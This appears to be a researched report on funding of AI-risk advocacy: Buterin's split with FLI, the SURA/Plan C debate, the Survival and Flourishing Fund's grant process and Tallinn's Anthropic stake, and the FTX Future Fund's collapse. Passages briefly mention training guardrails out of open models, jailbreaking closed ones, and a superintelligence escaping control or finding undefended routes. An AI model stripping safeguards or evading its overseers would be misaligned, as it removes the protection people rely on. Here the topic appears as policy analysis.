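His objection also doesn't fit FLI well. Its oldest campaign for binding law concerns autonomous weapons, whose main buyers are armed forces. FLI may fail to win a treaty, or may win one full of exceptions, but it has not ignored the agencies that Buterin worries about. A rule that exempts those agencies would still cover the companies that build the most capable models. The exemption would matter most if a government could get a version without safeguards from those companies.

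### From safeguards to bans

Buterin's remaining argument is that restrictions could give a great deal of power to the few companies able to build closed models. If a model's safeguards are easy to remove, officials will notice that they cannot recall an open-weight model and may ban the release of such models, leaving only closed ones legal.

Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the pressure arises because the technology industry has no good answer to the easiest question for a security official to ask: whether foreigners or criminals can train the guardrails out of an open model. Buterin's evidence that safeguards are easy to strip out therefore strengthens his opponents' case for a ban as well as his own case for d/acc. The choice between them depends on whether defences can spread before someone misuses the models, and nobody knows that yet.

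Leicht expects officials to look beyond open models and also ask whether paying customers can jailbreak a closed model, whether rivals can copy it through its public interface, and whether thieves can steal it from a data centre. Such scrutiny would restrict closed companies too, rather than hand the market to one of them.

In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Foreigners who relied on them had good reason to resent a safety policy that sorted users by nationality, as Buterin had warned three months earlier. But the order hurt the company most people would have picked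 as Washington's "good guy". It was also an export control, a tool governments had long before FLI bought any advertisements.

In at least one case, lawmakers have responded to the difficulty of restricting open models by proposing to exempt them, not ban them. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports strict AI regulation, discusses the proposed rule in *AI #179 Part 2*. The rule would require developers to be able to shut down their models, with fines of up to roughly $20 million a day. It exempts open-weight models because nobody can build a kill switch into a file that anyone can copy. Mowshowitz thinks the exemption rewards open models for being harder to control.

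According to Buterin, the logic of FLI's position leads to a "good-guy" company, but that is close to the opposite of what FLI asks for. FLI wants nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe, and it criticised all the leading companies in its safety index. Buterin is justified in expecting a conflict over open models, though, because FLI's programme would limit the most capable open-weight models. A ban on superintelligence would apply to open versions too, and the approval that Anthony Aguirre proposes for the most capable systems would be hard to reconcile with publishing them freely.

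### What he praised, and what he paid for

Buterin still approved of some of FLI's work. He called the Pro-Human AI Declaration a good philosophical path and was glad that it brought together conservatives, progressives, libertarians and religious leaders. He also praised FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power, wished the institute well and urged it to be careful.

Buterin's praise for the declaration is slightly awkward, because its specific demands, such as criminal liability for executives, would require the kind of law that takes a large political campaign to pass. He seems to have endorsed its principles, especially keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power, rather than every demand.

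Buterin contrasted FLI's work with his own recent allocation of about $40 million. Much of it was for secure hardware, and his other priorities included air filtration, early detection of pandemics, and software whose correctness people can verify. He wants the results to be open source, so that a hospital in Nigeria could use them without needing an American company's permission.

The sum is about 8% of what he says FLI got for his tokens, and a little less than FLI spent in 2025. MEXC notes that secure hardware also benefits Ethereum users. Buterin therefore has a clearer financial interest in his own programme than in anything FLI has asked for, though that is hardly an argument against secure hardware.

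### The case for political action

FLI's reply, as Buterin reported it, is that if AGI is a few years away and AI companies are paying lobbyists to prevent regulation, a group that sticks to research leaves the decision to the companies. Aguirre had given a fuller answer a year before Buterin's post in *Keep the Future Human*, where he argued that AGI on its present course would either concentrate power in whoever controls it or escape control altogether. On that view, preventing AGI is the best protection against the authoritarian outcome that Buterin fears. Aguirre would still allow powerful AI tools that people can direct, which leaves room for much of d/acc.

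Buterin's own proposals also depend on politics. Legislatures and courts set liability rules. The weekly signatures would need a law or a treaty, which chip companies would fight at least as hard as they have fought milder rules. It is hard to see how he could get either without the large coordinated campaigns he distrusts. He could reply that he wants smaller and more varied campaigns, or that his hardware limit is for emergencies, but the public support and machinery for that limit would have to exist before the emergency began.

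Defensive technologies such as filters and verified software are useful against people who misuse AI, but a superintelligence with its own aims could look for a route that nobody had defended. Defenders also cannot test their work against an attacker more capable than they are. Advocates of a ban therefore think that d/acc can reduce the damage from weaker systems but cannot make it safe to build stronger ones. Buterin's willingness to cut computing power by up to 99% suggests that he partly agrees.

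Still, the defenders of political action have not shown that it works. A governor can veto a bill that voters support and legislators have passed, as FLI found in California, whereas better air filters make a hospital safer even if every AI bill fails.

### SURA, Plan C and the closed race

Eight months after the post, Buterin entered a dispute about people who work at AI companies and believe that the work may be catastrophic. On 31 October, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) had criticised the idea that a safety-minded company should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and that its employees should resign and warn the public. Scott Alexander, an influential blogger whom Buterin has admired since his teens, coined SURA for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness".

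Alexander sorted the alternatives into two plans. He prefers Plan A, a global pause that would ideally last decades. Plan C applies if there is no global pause. The AI companies most concerned about safety would try to be well ahead of the others. They would stop together near the threshold of superintelligence and use their lead to research alignment, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They would release their system just before a less careful competitor caught up.

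Plan C depends on the length of the lead. Suppose company A is two months ahead of a reckless competitor but only a week ahead of company B. A has two months for safety research if it trusts B to stop as well, but only a week if it doesn't. Alexander accepts that this would be dangerous, but he thinks a short period of research on very advanced systems is better than none.

Buterin (2026) published his answer, *Contra Scott on SURA*, on 28 November. He claimed only medium confidence and said anyone with more was "totally crazy". He pointed out that in two years AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and he took seriously the view that superintelligence capable of destroying the world might be less than three years away. If people at the leading companies sincerely believe that, he wrote, it is natural to ask why they are still building it at full speed.

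Buterin's moral objection to Plan C draws on Alexander's earlier distinction between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which serve good and bad people equally well, and asymmetric ones, such as honest debate, which work better for those who are right. He regards a race for technological dominance as symmetric, because any company can call itself the good one and conclude that it must get ahead of the rest. In his view, Plan C amounts to nearly the same thing as a nationalist's call for America to dominate AI, though the nationalist's tone is cruder.

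He also doubts the assumptions. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists three: that anyone can align such a system, that developers can separate its abilities from its safety, and that the leader can keep control under intense pressure. If several companies followed Plan C, each might see the others' faster work or weaker safeguards as a threat, which would give it reasons to keep secrets and trust fewer and fewer outsiders. Buterin thinks the intellectual scene around the San Francisco companies has already moved from building large coalitions to small ones.

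According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin also objected that the companies' plans to share their wealth mainly concern citizens of their own countries and leave everyone else to rely on their generosity, with no enforceable claim. This is partly why he sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. Some Americans call these developers "distillation attackers" because they train models on the outputs of stronger ones, but he finds it hard to take the insult seriously.

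Besides open release, Buterin considered what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and about open models. EconoTimes describes his "transparent sandbox", in which parts of a model's weights would sit in different jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all. As with the weekly signatures he proposed in 2025, several parties would have to cooperate before anyone could use the system's full power. He presented SURA as one option for workers who think their company's research is too dangerous, and working on a purely beneficial project or leaving quietly as less confrontational ones.

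Alexander thought this missed his point. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he said he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first. He rejected giving up alone after negotiations fail. He compared this to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. The correction is fair, because Buterin's opening summary makes Plan C sound like Alexander's first choice.

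Ben Pace answered with a different comparison, in which Mexico's drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government and a group of citizens raises its own army to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. He asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them too. Alexander's examples have a better side whose victory is clearly preferable to its defeat, but in Pace's the better side is preparing the same disaster as the cartels.

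A calculation with invented numbers shows why they disagree. Suppose catastrophe has a 5% chance if the world pauses and a 50% chance if a reckless company wins the race. If careful companies stop and raise the alarm, the chance of a global pause is 20%. If they keep racing, it is 10%, but one of them will win if there is no pause. Let r be the risk when a careful company wins:

Stopping: 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 50% = 41%

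Racing: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × r

If r is 30%, racing lowers the total risk to 27.5%, and Alexander is right. If r is 45%, the total risk is 41% whether or not the careful company races, so it gains nothing by racing. Buterin's doubts about alignment and behaviour under pressure are reasons to think r is high. He would probably add that the calculation leaves out the danger that a careful company keeps control and then rules badly.

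Other critics of Alexander rejected the choice he offered. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that public resignations work. He also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, since both sides want a global pause. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a leading company stop its research on new capabilities and move the staff to safety and products. If no other company followed, it could start training again. The company would lose some of its lead, but the pause would test whether rivals are willing to stop. Under Alexander's plan, that would remain a guess until the most dangerous moment.

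Buterin is closer to FLI on the closed race than his March post suggests. FLI has warned since 2017 that competition would lead developers to cut corners, and like him, it distrusts any company's promise to win the race and then behave well.

### Donor and grantee compared

| Issue | Buterin | FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | An emergency measure lasting one or two years | At least six months (2023); no superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it (2025) |
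| Open-weight models | Wants them widely available, partly for defence | Its proposed limits on the most capable AI would cover open models too |
| Liability | Mainly users, and owners of badly secured equipment | Makers, whole supply chains and, for the worst harms, executives |
| Computing limits | A shared switch that cuts 90% to 99% of capacity and allows no exemptions | Standing caps, in Aguirre's proposal |
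| Concentration of power | Spread technology and defences so that nobody dominates | Laws and public pressure against it |

Buterin and the institute disagree most about open models and liability. They also differ over when a pause should happen and how long it should last, but both would accept government limits on computing power that most of the AI industry would consider extreme. Neither wants one company or country to control superintelligence.

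### What the disagreement shows about control

Buterin's objections are good evidence that he did not direct FLI's policies. He told the institute privately, more than once, that he disagreed, and it then ran the largest advertising campaign in its history. He is unlikely to have invented the disagreement to protect his reputation, because he had been publicly arguing for decentralised defence since 2023. The disagreement also counts against the crypto-ideology hypothesis, since FLI accepted his money without adopting his decentralist views.

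The evidence does not cover FLI's other donors or its directors. It also does not rule out selection, since Buterin says he funded FLI because he liked its roadmap. His complaints are weak evidence about the first year or two after the gift, when he and FLI may have agreed on most things.

### Can a donor disown the gift?

Buterin can disown FLI's positions and refuse to let anyone cite his money as an endorsement of them. A journalist who presents FLI's policies as his after March 2026 would be wrong. But he cannot recover the gift, and he is still part of the reason FLI can run campaigns he dislikes.

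Buterin bears some responsibility for the advertisements, but less than the FLI directors who chose to buy them. He expected to give perhaps a twentieth of what FLI received, and he could not have known in 2021 that ChatGPT would turn AI into a subject for mass politics. But FLI was already asking for new laws, and he knew that an unconditional gift would leave it free to change its plans.

He could try to offset the effects by funding work he prefers, as he has done with the $40 million. He could also have restricted his gift to FLI to biological and nuclear risks, or paid it in yearly instalments. Either would have let him hold FLI to its roadmap, but it would also have given his critics a much better case that he controlled what FLI asked governments to do.

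## Donors who sit on boards or choose grantees: Jaan Tallinn and others

Jaan Tallinn has sat on FLI's board since it began, which gives him a vote on its policies that Vitalik Buterin never had, though Buterin gave FLI most of its money. Tallinn also funds a yearly round of grants to other AI-risk groups and makes the final decision on the amounts. He owns a large stake in Anthropic, one of the companies that FLI wants governments to restrain.

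### From Skype to crypto to Anthropic

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa, used similar technology to help build Skype, and invested the proceeds in young technology companies. One was DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, and Kahn traces Tallinn's fear of superhuman AI to his time as an investor there. Tallinn co-founded FLI in 2014, the year of Ethereum's first public sale, so he was worried about AI before anyone could have become rich from ether.

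He has published no breakdown of how much of his giving comes from crypto. In 2020, when he kept most of his wealth in tokens, Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, committed himself to a minimum amount of giving for each of the next five years. The minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether. For 2021 this came to:

20,000 × $718.11 ≈ $14.4 million

Tallinn gave $22 million in 2021, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*. By 2024 his minimum had risen to $42 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51 million in grants. The minimum was tied to the price of ether, but that doesn't prove he sold ether to fund his giving. He has said that crypto prices and a shortage of assets he could sell both limited how much he gave, so tokens probably paid for a large part of it.

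That is likely to change because of Anthropic. Its co-founder Dario Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). In May Tallinn led a $124 million funding round, and MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists Dustin Moskovitz as another investor. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two funders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, were therefore both early investors in Anthropic.

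Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, an offering that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calls historic in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. Faisal (2026) puts the reported value of Tallinn's stake at about $18 billion in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*. That is twenty times an estimate of his entire fortune in 2019. Unless he also holds many billions in cryptocurrency, most of his wealth now comes from AI, and "crypto donor" describes his past giving better than his future giving.

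### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The fund advises Tallinn, and sometimes other donors, on whom to support. Applicants first need a small advance called a speculation grant, which guarantees them a place in the round. The people who approve these advances, chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, have a lot of freedom. For example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute as he saw fit.

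A panel of "recommenders" then assesses the applications. In earlier rounds, at least, Tallinn drew up the list of candidates for the panel and made the final selection partly random. The 2025 panel had twelve recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Six worked on a main track, three on a "fairness" track, and three on a "freedom" track, which is meant to prevent AI from concentrating authority.

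Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how quickly the benefit of further dollars would shrink. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct the first dollar and later ones. A computer program then allocates the money in small steps.

Suppose Tallinn has $110,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Raj. Ana likes a group that campaigns for licensing and a research lab. She values the first dollar to the campaign group at 8 and the first dollar to the lab at 4. For each, the value of further dollars falls steadily, reaching zero at $80,000. Raj likes only a group that defends open-weight models. Tallinn values the first dollar he entrusts to Ana at 10 and the first he entrusts to Raj at 5. For each recommender, the value of further dollars falls steadily, reaching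 zero at $100,000.

The program hands out $1,000 at a time, always through the recommender Tallinn values most at that point. The first $50,000 all goes through Ana, because only then has her value fallen to Raj's starting value of 5. After that Raj directs two dollars for every one that Ana directs, which keeps their values level. If a and b are the amounts they direct, in thousands of dollars, the money runs out when:

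10 − 0.1a = 5 − 0.05b, with a + b = 110

This gives Ana $70,000 and Raj $40,000. The same rule splits Ana's share into $50,000 for the campaign and $20,000 for the lab. Raj gives his whole share to the open-weight group, even if Ana thinks the group is useless.

Now suppose Tallinn trusts Raj less, and values the first dollar he directs at 2 instead of 5:

| Recipient | Raj starts at 5 | Raj starts at 2 |
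|---|---|---|
| Licensing campaign | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Research lab | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Open-weight group | $40,000 | $25,000 |

Tallinn has cut the open-weight group's grant by more than a third without giving an opinion of it. He can also cut a grant directly, because the process lets him adjust the amounts at the end, and he can make grants that the panel did not endorse.

The 2025 figures suggest that Tallinn's trust in the recommenders mattered a great deal. The fund had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the freedom recommenders directed $14.0 million and the fairness recommenders $1.8 million. The fund cautions that recommenders often funded applications outside their own track, so the track labels are only a rough guide to what the money supported. Still, the three people on the freedom track directed almost as much as the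 six on the main track, which would have been very unlikely unless Tallinn rated them highly.

Tallinn also publishes his philanthropic priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund passed them on as guidance when it announced its 2026 round, and the people who approve the advances are supposed to take them into account. The priorities have included liability laws, labelling requirements, certified data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, which resembles Buterin's proposal for emergency cuts in computing power. Grantees and outsiders can evidently influence Tallinn too. When a critic told him online that such measures would put too little pressure on AI companies, he thanked the critic and passed the comment to the people drafting an update.

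### Who gets the money

The fund has grown quickly. Its first round, in late 2019, distributed $2.0 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The main round totaled $19.9 million in 2024, and the fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025 and $63 million in 2026, when Moskovitz joined. These rounds leave out much of Tallinn's giving; in 2024, the main round made up less than two-fifths of the $51 million in grants he reported.

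The ten groups below work wholly or partly on AI policy and together received about 30% of the 2025 total. The earlier figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
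| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | none | $1,022,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | none | $756,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $183,000 | $572,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |

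The AI Policy Institute did not name its first donors in 2023, but Tallinn is now a documented donor. He also gave $1.3 million over the two years to the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank with both conservative and liberal donors, more than the $976,000 it received from Coefficient Giving. His support for the foundation counts against critics' description of the whole network as an arm of the Democratic Party.

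The list also doesn't fit the hypothesis that crypto ideology leads donors to favour decentralisation over control. That preference should be clearest in the freedom track, but the track's largest recommendation, $1.56 million, was for MIRI, which wants governments to agree internationally to halt the development of superintelligence. Another $1.5 million of Tallinn's money, almost all of it from the main track, went to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Buterin had warned FLI against relying on that kind of safeguard.

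The recommenders come from a small circle. Two on the main track in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. The fund has had a rule that recommenders cannot direct money to a group with which they have a conflict of interest, and the main track gave MIRI only $46,000. Scott Alexander was on the main track in 2024, and Zvi Mowshowitz was a freedom recommender in both years. Both helped distribute Tallinn's money and were among the writers who later argued over whether safety-minded companies should stop. That dispute is some evidence that he doesn't choose recommenders who all think alike, though all of them take catastrophic risk from AI seriously.

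The process can also produce grants that many recommenders dislike, because it favours applications that at least one person is excited about. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly disowned a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, but the recommendation stayed on the list. Winning over one enthusiastic recommender therefore helps a group more than appealing to the panel's average opinion.

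### Renewals and matching money

Groups must reapply for each round, and past grants don't guarantee future ones. Recommended funding for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund fell by half between 2024 and 2025, while MIRI's rose thirtyfold. Tallinn called the money "ridiculously contested". The competition and uncertainty give groups an obvious reason to stay close to his published priorities, but the recommenders change from round to round, so groups can't know who will evaluate their next application.

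In 2025 the fund began to offer part of its money as matching pledges, which a group receives only if it raises money elsewhere. They made up $9.7 million of that year's recommendations. MIRI could claim $1.39 million of its total only by raising the same amount from other donors. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a lower rate, 25 cents from Tallinn for each outside dollar, so it needed $2.78 million from others to collect its full $696,000:

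$696,000 / 0.25 = $2,784,000

The fund says one purpose of the pledges is to make its grantees more independent. The pledges do reduce the grantees' reliance on Tallinn, but they also let him influence where other donors' money goes.

Jed McCaleb, the co-founder of Ripple and Stellar, was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's other crypto donor. He and Tallinn were the two funders of its first round in 2021, according to the fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021). *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) names both men again for the second round. Together, the two rounds distributed $19.4 million. The fund was then supporting work on existential risks in general, so McCaleb's participation does not by itself show that he funded AI policy.

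### Two descriptions of a board seat

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has described Tallinn's role in two ways. The older version of its finances page said that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", and stated no limit on his influence. The newer version says that he "has donated to FLI in the past" and shares decisions with four other directors, who are bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules. It still acknowledges his influence, since it says that "no other donor" influences FLI's positions.

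The newer wording includes two useful points: Tallinn cannot carry a vote alone, and he sits on the board because he co-founded FLI, not because he donated. He would presumably still be a director if he had never given FLI money. But five people who have worked together for years rarely decide things by formal vote, and a director who might donate again may have more influence than his one vote gives him. FLI does not say how much he gave or when.

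Conflict policies usually cover transactions, such as a contract with a director's company. FLI's description of Tallinn's role leaves unclear whether its policy requires a director with a fortune in Anthropic shares to leave the room when the board discusses limits on Anthropic. FLI refuses donations from AI companies and now names Anthropic as an example, but the rule as worded does not cover the companies' shareholders. Tallinn could sell some of his shares and give FLI the proceeds without breaking it.

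Tallinn's board seat also gives him a say over Buterin's money. In 2022 he was a director of the Lightcone Foundation, which held much of FLI's reserves, so he, rather than Buterin, had a vote on how to spend Buterin's gift.

Tallinn may also sit on the board of the Center for AI Safety. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, lists him as a member. The center and its action fund were together recommended for $2.8 million in the 2024 round. If the listing is right, Tallinn was funding an organisation that he helped govern.

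### The Anthropic stake

Tallinn's policy views are at least as strict as FLI's. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI did not stay under human control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said that AI was helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop", though people could keep using current models during a moratorium. He welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

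Critics object that he helped start a company that does what he says is dangerous, and that his shares give him a reason to go easy on it.

Tallinn has replied to the first criticism that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that famous founders raise money easily, so Anthropic would have existed without him and ordinary venture capitalists would have kept the profits. He expects his philanthropy to grow with his wealth, and thinks the world needs it most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do well. He concedes that the criticism is fair if one judges the policy by what would happen if everyone like him followed it.

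His argument is persuasive about the money, since investors later put far larger sums into Anthropic, but weaker about reputation. An investment by someone known for his fear of AI could reassure engineers who were deciding whether to join, and Tallinn accepts that it may have helped the company recruit. The plan also depended on selling the shares in time. He admitted before the listing that it would not work well if dangerous AI arrived very soon. In 2025 he said he had no plan for spending his fortune before money stopped mattering, which by his own forecast is now only a few years away.

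The second criticism has less support. If a moratorium on training cut the value of his stake by a tenth, he would lose $1.8 billion, about fifty times what the fund recommended in 2025. A person protecting that investment would be unlikely to call for a moratorium on television. Dina mentions a suspicion that the largest AI companies ask for regulation to hold back competitors, and a freeze that left existing models on sale would keep newcomers out. But it would also prevent Anthropic from building the better models that investors expect, and its share price presumably reflects that expectation.

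Anthropic does not share his position. Days before the interview, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that a limit based only on how well a model predicts text could push companies towards riskier kinds of training. Kaplan was discussing how to design limits, not calling for training to stop.

FLI's record also fits Tallinn's beliefs better than his investments. It graded Anthropic along with other companies in its safety index and wants to prohibit the superintelligence that Anthropic and its rivals are trying to build. His Anthropic shares might still affect smaller choices, such as which company FLI criticises first, but an outsider would need the board's minutes to find out.

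### A mostly selective kind of power

Tallinn clearly selects grantees, but the grant lists contain little sign that he controls what they say. He picks the people who choose the grantees, publishes the policies he favours, and can change the result. Almost every grant in 2024 and 2025 was for "general support", which lets the group decide how to use the money. Several of the largest policy grantees also had settled views before these rounds; MIRI, for example, was warning about superintelligence long before the fund existed.

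The possibility that groups adapt to Tallinn's priorities in advance is harder to dismiss, because they can read those priorities before applying for a grant. The large swings between rounds make it more tempting to follow them.

Tallinn shares control of FLI as a director, but his influence is hard to separate from that of the other directors, who have signed many of the same letters. The best evidence of it would be a record of a vote on which he and the others disagreed, whether his view won or lost. FLI has not published one.

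He may soon have much more power to decide which AI-risk groups grow, even if he never attends another board meeting. Selling 1% of an $18 billion stake would raise $180 million before tax, more than five times the fund's recommendations for 2025.

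## Dependence on one donor: the collapse of FTX and the value of reserves

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, funded AI-risk groups for less than a year. His foundation opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. Groups that had counted on his money had to scale back their plans, and several paid back grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sold a large crypto gift for cash in 2021, could spend the same period rethinking its strategy.

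### 262 grants in under four months

By mid-June 2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, more than $1 million a day since its launch. About $20 million of this went to AI projects, compared with $30 million for work on pandemics and other catastrophes and $34 million for expanding the effective altruism movement.

The fund's staff picked 25 grants themselves, most of them large. They also held a three-week open call and funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications, about 4%. The other 168 grants came from "regrantors", people outside the fund who each had a budget to give away.

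| Who chose the grants | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |
| Total | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

The sums are rounded, so the money columns do not add up exactly.

*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* explained that large donors often miss good opportunities and that the fund hoped to find them through other people's networks. The program started with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, whose budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Regrantors developed their own grant ideas and dealt with the grantees. Staff checked each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and sent the money. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and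 volume of their grants, which gave them a reason to make grants quickly.

About half of the AI money therefore went to projects that Bankman-Fried's staff had approved but not found themselves. This makes it less likely that he picked groups for their views on AI policy, although his staff did pick the regrantors. The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, which protected them from flattery and tailored pitches but made it harder for outsiders to notice if one of them was funding a friend.

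Regrantors were supposed to look for new projects, and the fund was less likely to approve their grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported. A new project usually has no savings or second donor, so this policy favoured the groups that would suffer most if FTX failed.

Several recipients of FTX money worked on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, received $1.25 million. FTX money also went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, and to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong and is separate from FLI's Lightcone Foundation. Effective Ventures received $26.8 million. It was then the legal home of several effective altruist projects, including 80,000 Hours,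 which encourages people to take jobs in AI safety.

### Protect Our Future

Bankman-Fried's best-known political spending was on pandemic preparedness. Protect Our Future, a super PAC he financed almost alone, said it wanted to elect legislators who would prepare for the next pandemic. It spent about $24 million in the 2022 Democratic primaries, more than the Future Fund had given to AI projects by June of that year. Fairshake, the crypto industry's later super PAC, has a different purpose.

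Protect Our Future spent at least $7 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI governance but campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, and he lost. A rival campaign accused the super PAC of illegally coordinating with him, which the super PAC denied. Flynn's campaign may have used "red-boxing", a way around the ban on coordination in which a candidate puts suggested wording in a red box on his website and the super PAC copies it into advertisements.

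Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, gave the super PAC another $1 million. He later pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to make illegal political donations, in which FTX money went to politicians under his name. Public filings can therefore name the wrong donor even when the law requires disclosure.

When Bankman-Fried wanted a particular political result, he paid for the campaign himself, so he had no obvious need to pursue it by influencing his grantees. The Future Fund's AI grants were also a side interest compared with his political spending.

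### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. Groups that had hired staff or signed leases relying on a promised grant had little chance of getting the money.

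Groups that had already received grants faced clawbacks, which are demands by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money paid out before the collapse. Under US law, an estate can usually recover what an insolvent company paid out in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if the company got nothing of similar value in return. A gift almost by definition brings nothing of similar value in return, and the Future Fund made all its grants within the two years. Recipients' honesty gave them little protection, because the law mainly protects honest people who gave something of value in exchange.

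Effective Ventures reported in *EV updates* that its British and American charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, exactly what they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It promised that none of this money came from other donors without their agreement. A law firm it hired reviewed tens of thousands of messages and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the fraud, though Effective Ventures did not publish the findings in detail. It then decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly because the crisis had shown how one project's donor could endanger all the other projects.

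The Alignment Research Center decided to return its grant without waiting for a lawsuit. It explained in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. The center acknowledged that the choice was easy because it had not spent most of the grant and other donors were ready to replace it. It reserved the right to reconsider if the customers got their money back. By 2024 FTX's estate expected to repay most of them in full at November 2022 prices, partly because it had sold FTX's shares in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion. The center still returned the grant that year, minus its legal and administrative costs.

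BERI also returned all its FTX funds after settlement talks. The estate was slower to deal with the Center for AI Safety. In October 2023, nearly a year after the collapse, the estate's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court for permission to question the center about the $6.5 million it had received from FTX.

Small grantees had some protection because suing them was expensive. The FTX estate accepted, in the papers for its settlement with Effective Ventures, that it would cost too much to pursue many of the smaller groups to which Effective Ventures had passed FTX money.

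### What Lightcone Infrastructure lost

Lightcone Infrastructure had spent most of its FTX grants before the collapse, so it could not follow the Alignment Research Center's example. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining cash and assets, but the estate refused and sued. According to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a later appeal for donations, the group returned about half of its FTX money and spent the equivalent of another 15% on lawyers. Its head also spent most of his energy on the case for a year.

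Jaan Tallinn and an associated organisation put $1.7 million towards the settlement as an advance on future grants. Tallinn will pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommended grants.

Lightcone also lost Open Philanthropy as a funder. According to the appeal, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, would no longer accept recommendations to fund the group, and Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. Lightcone believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If so, the advisers were following the donor's wishes against their own judgement. But Lightcone wrote this while asking for money and had a reason to present its rejection as political.

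The group estimated very roughly that its three main funders of 2022 had each provided a third of its money. Two had gone, and the third would pay half:

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

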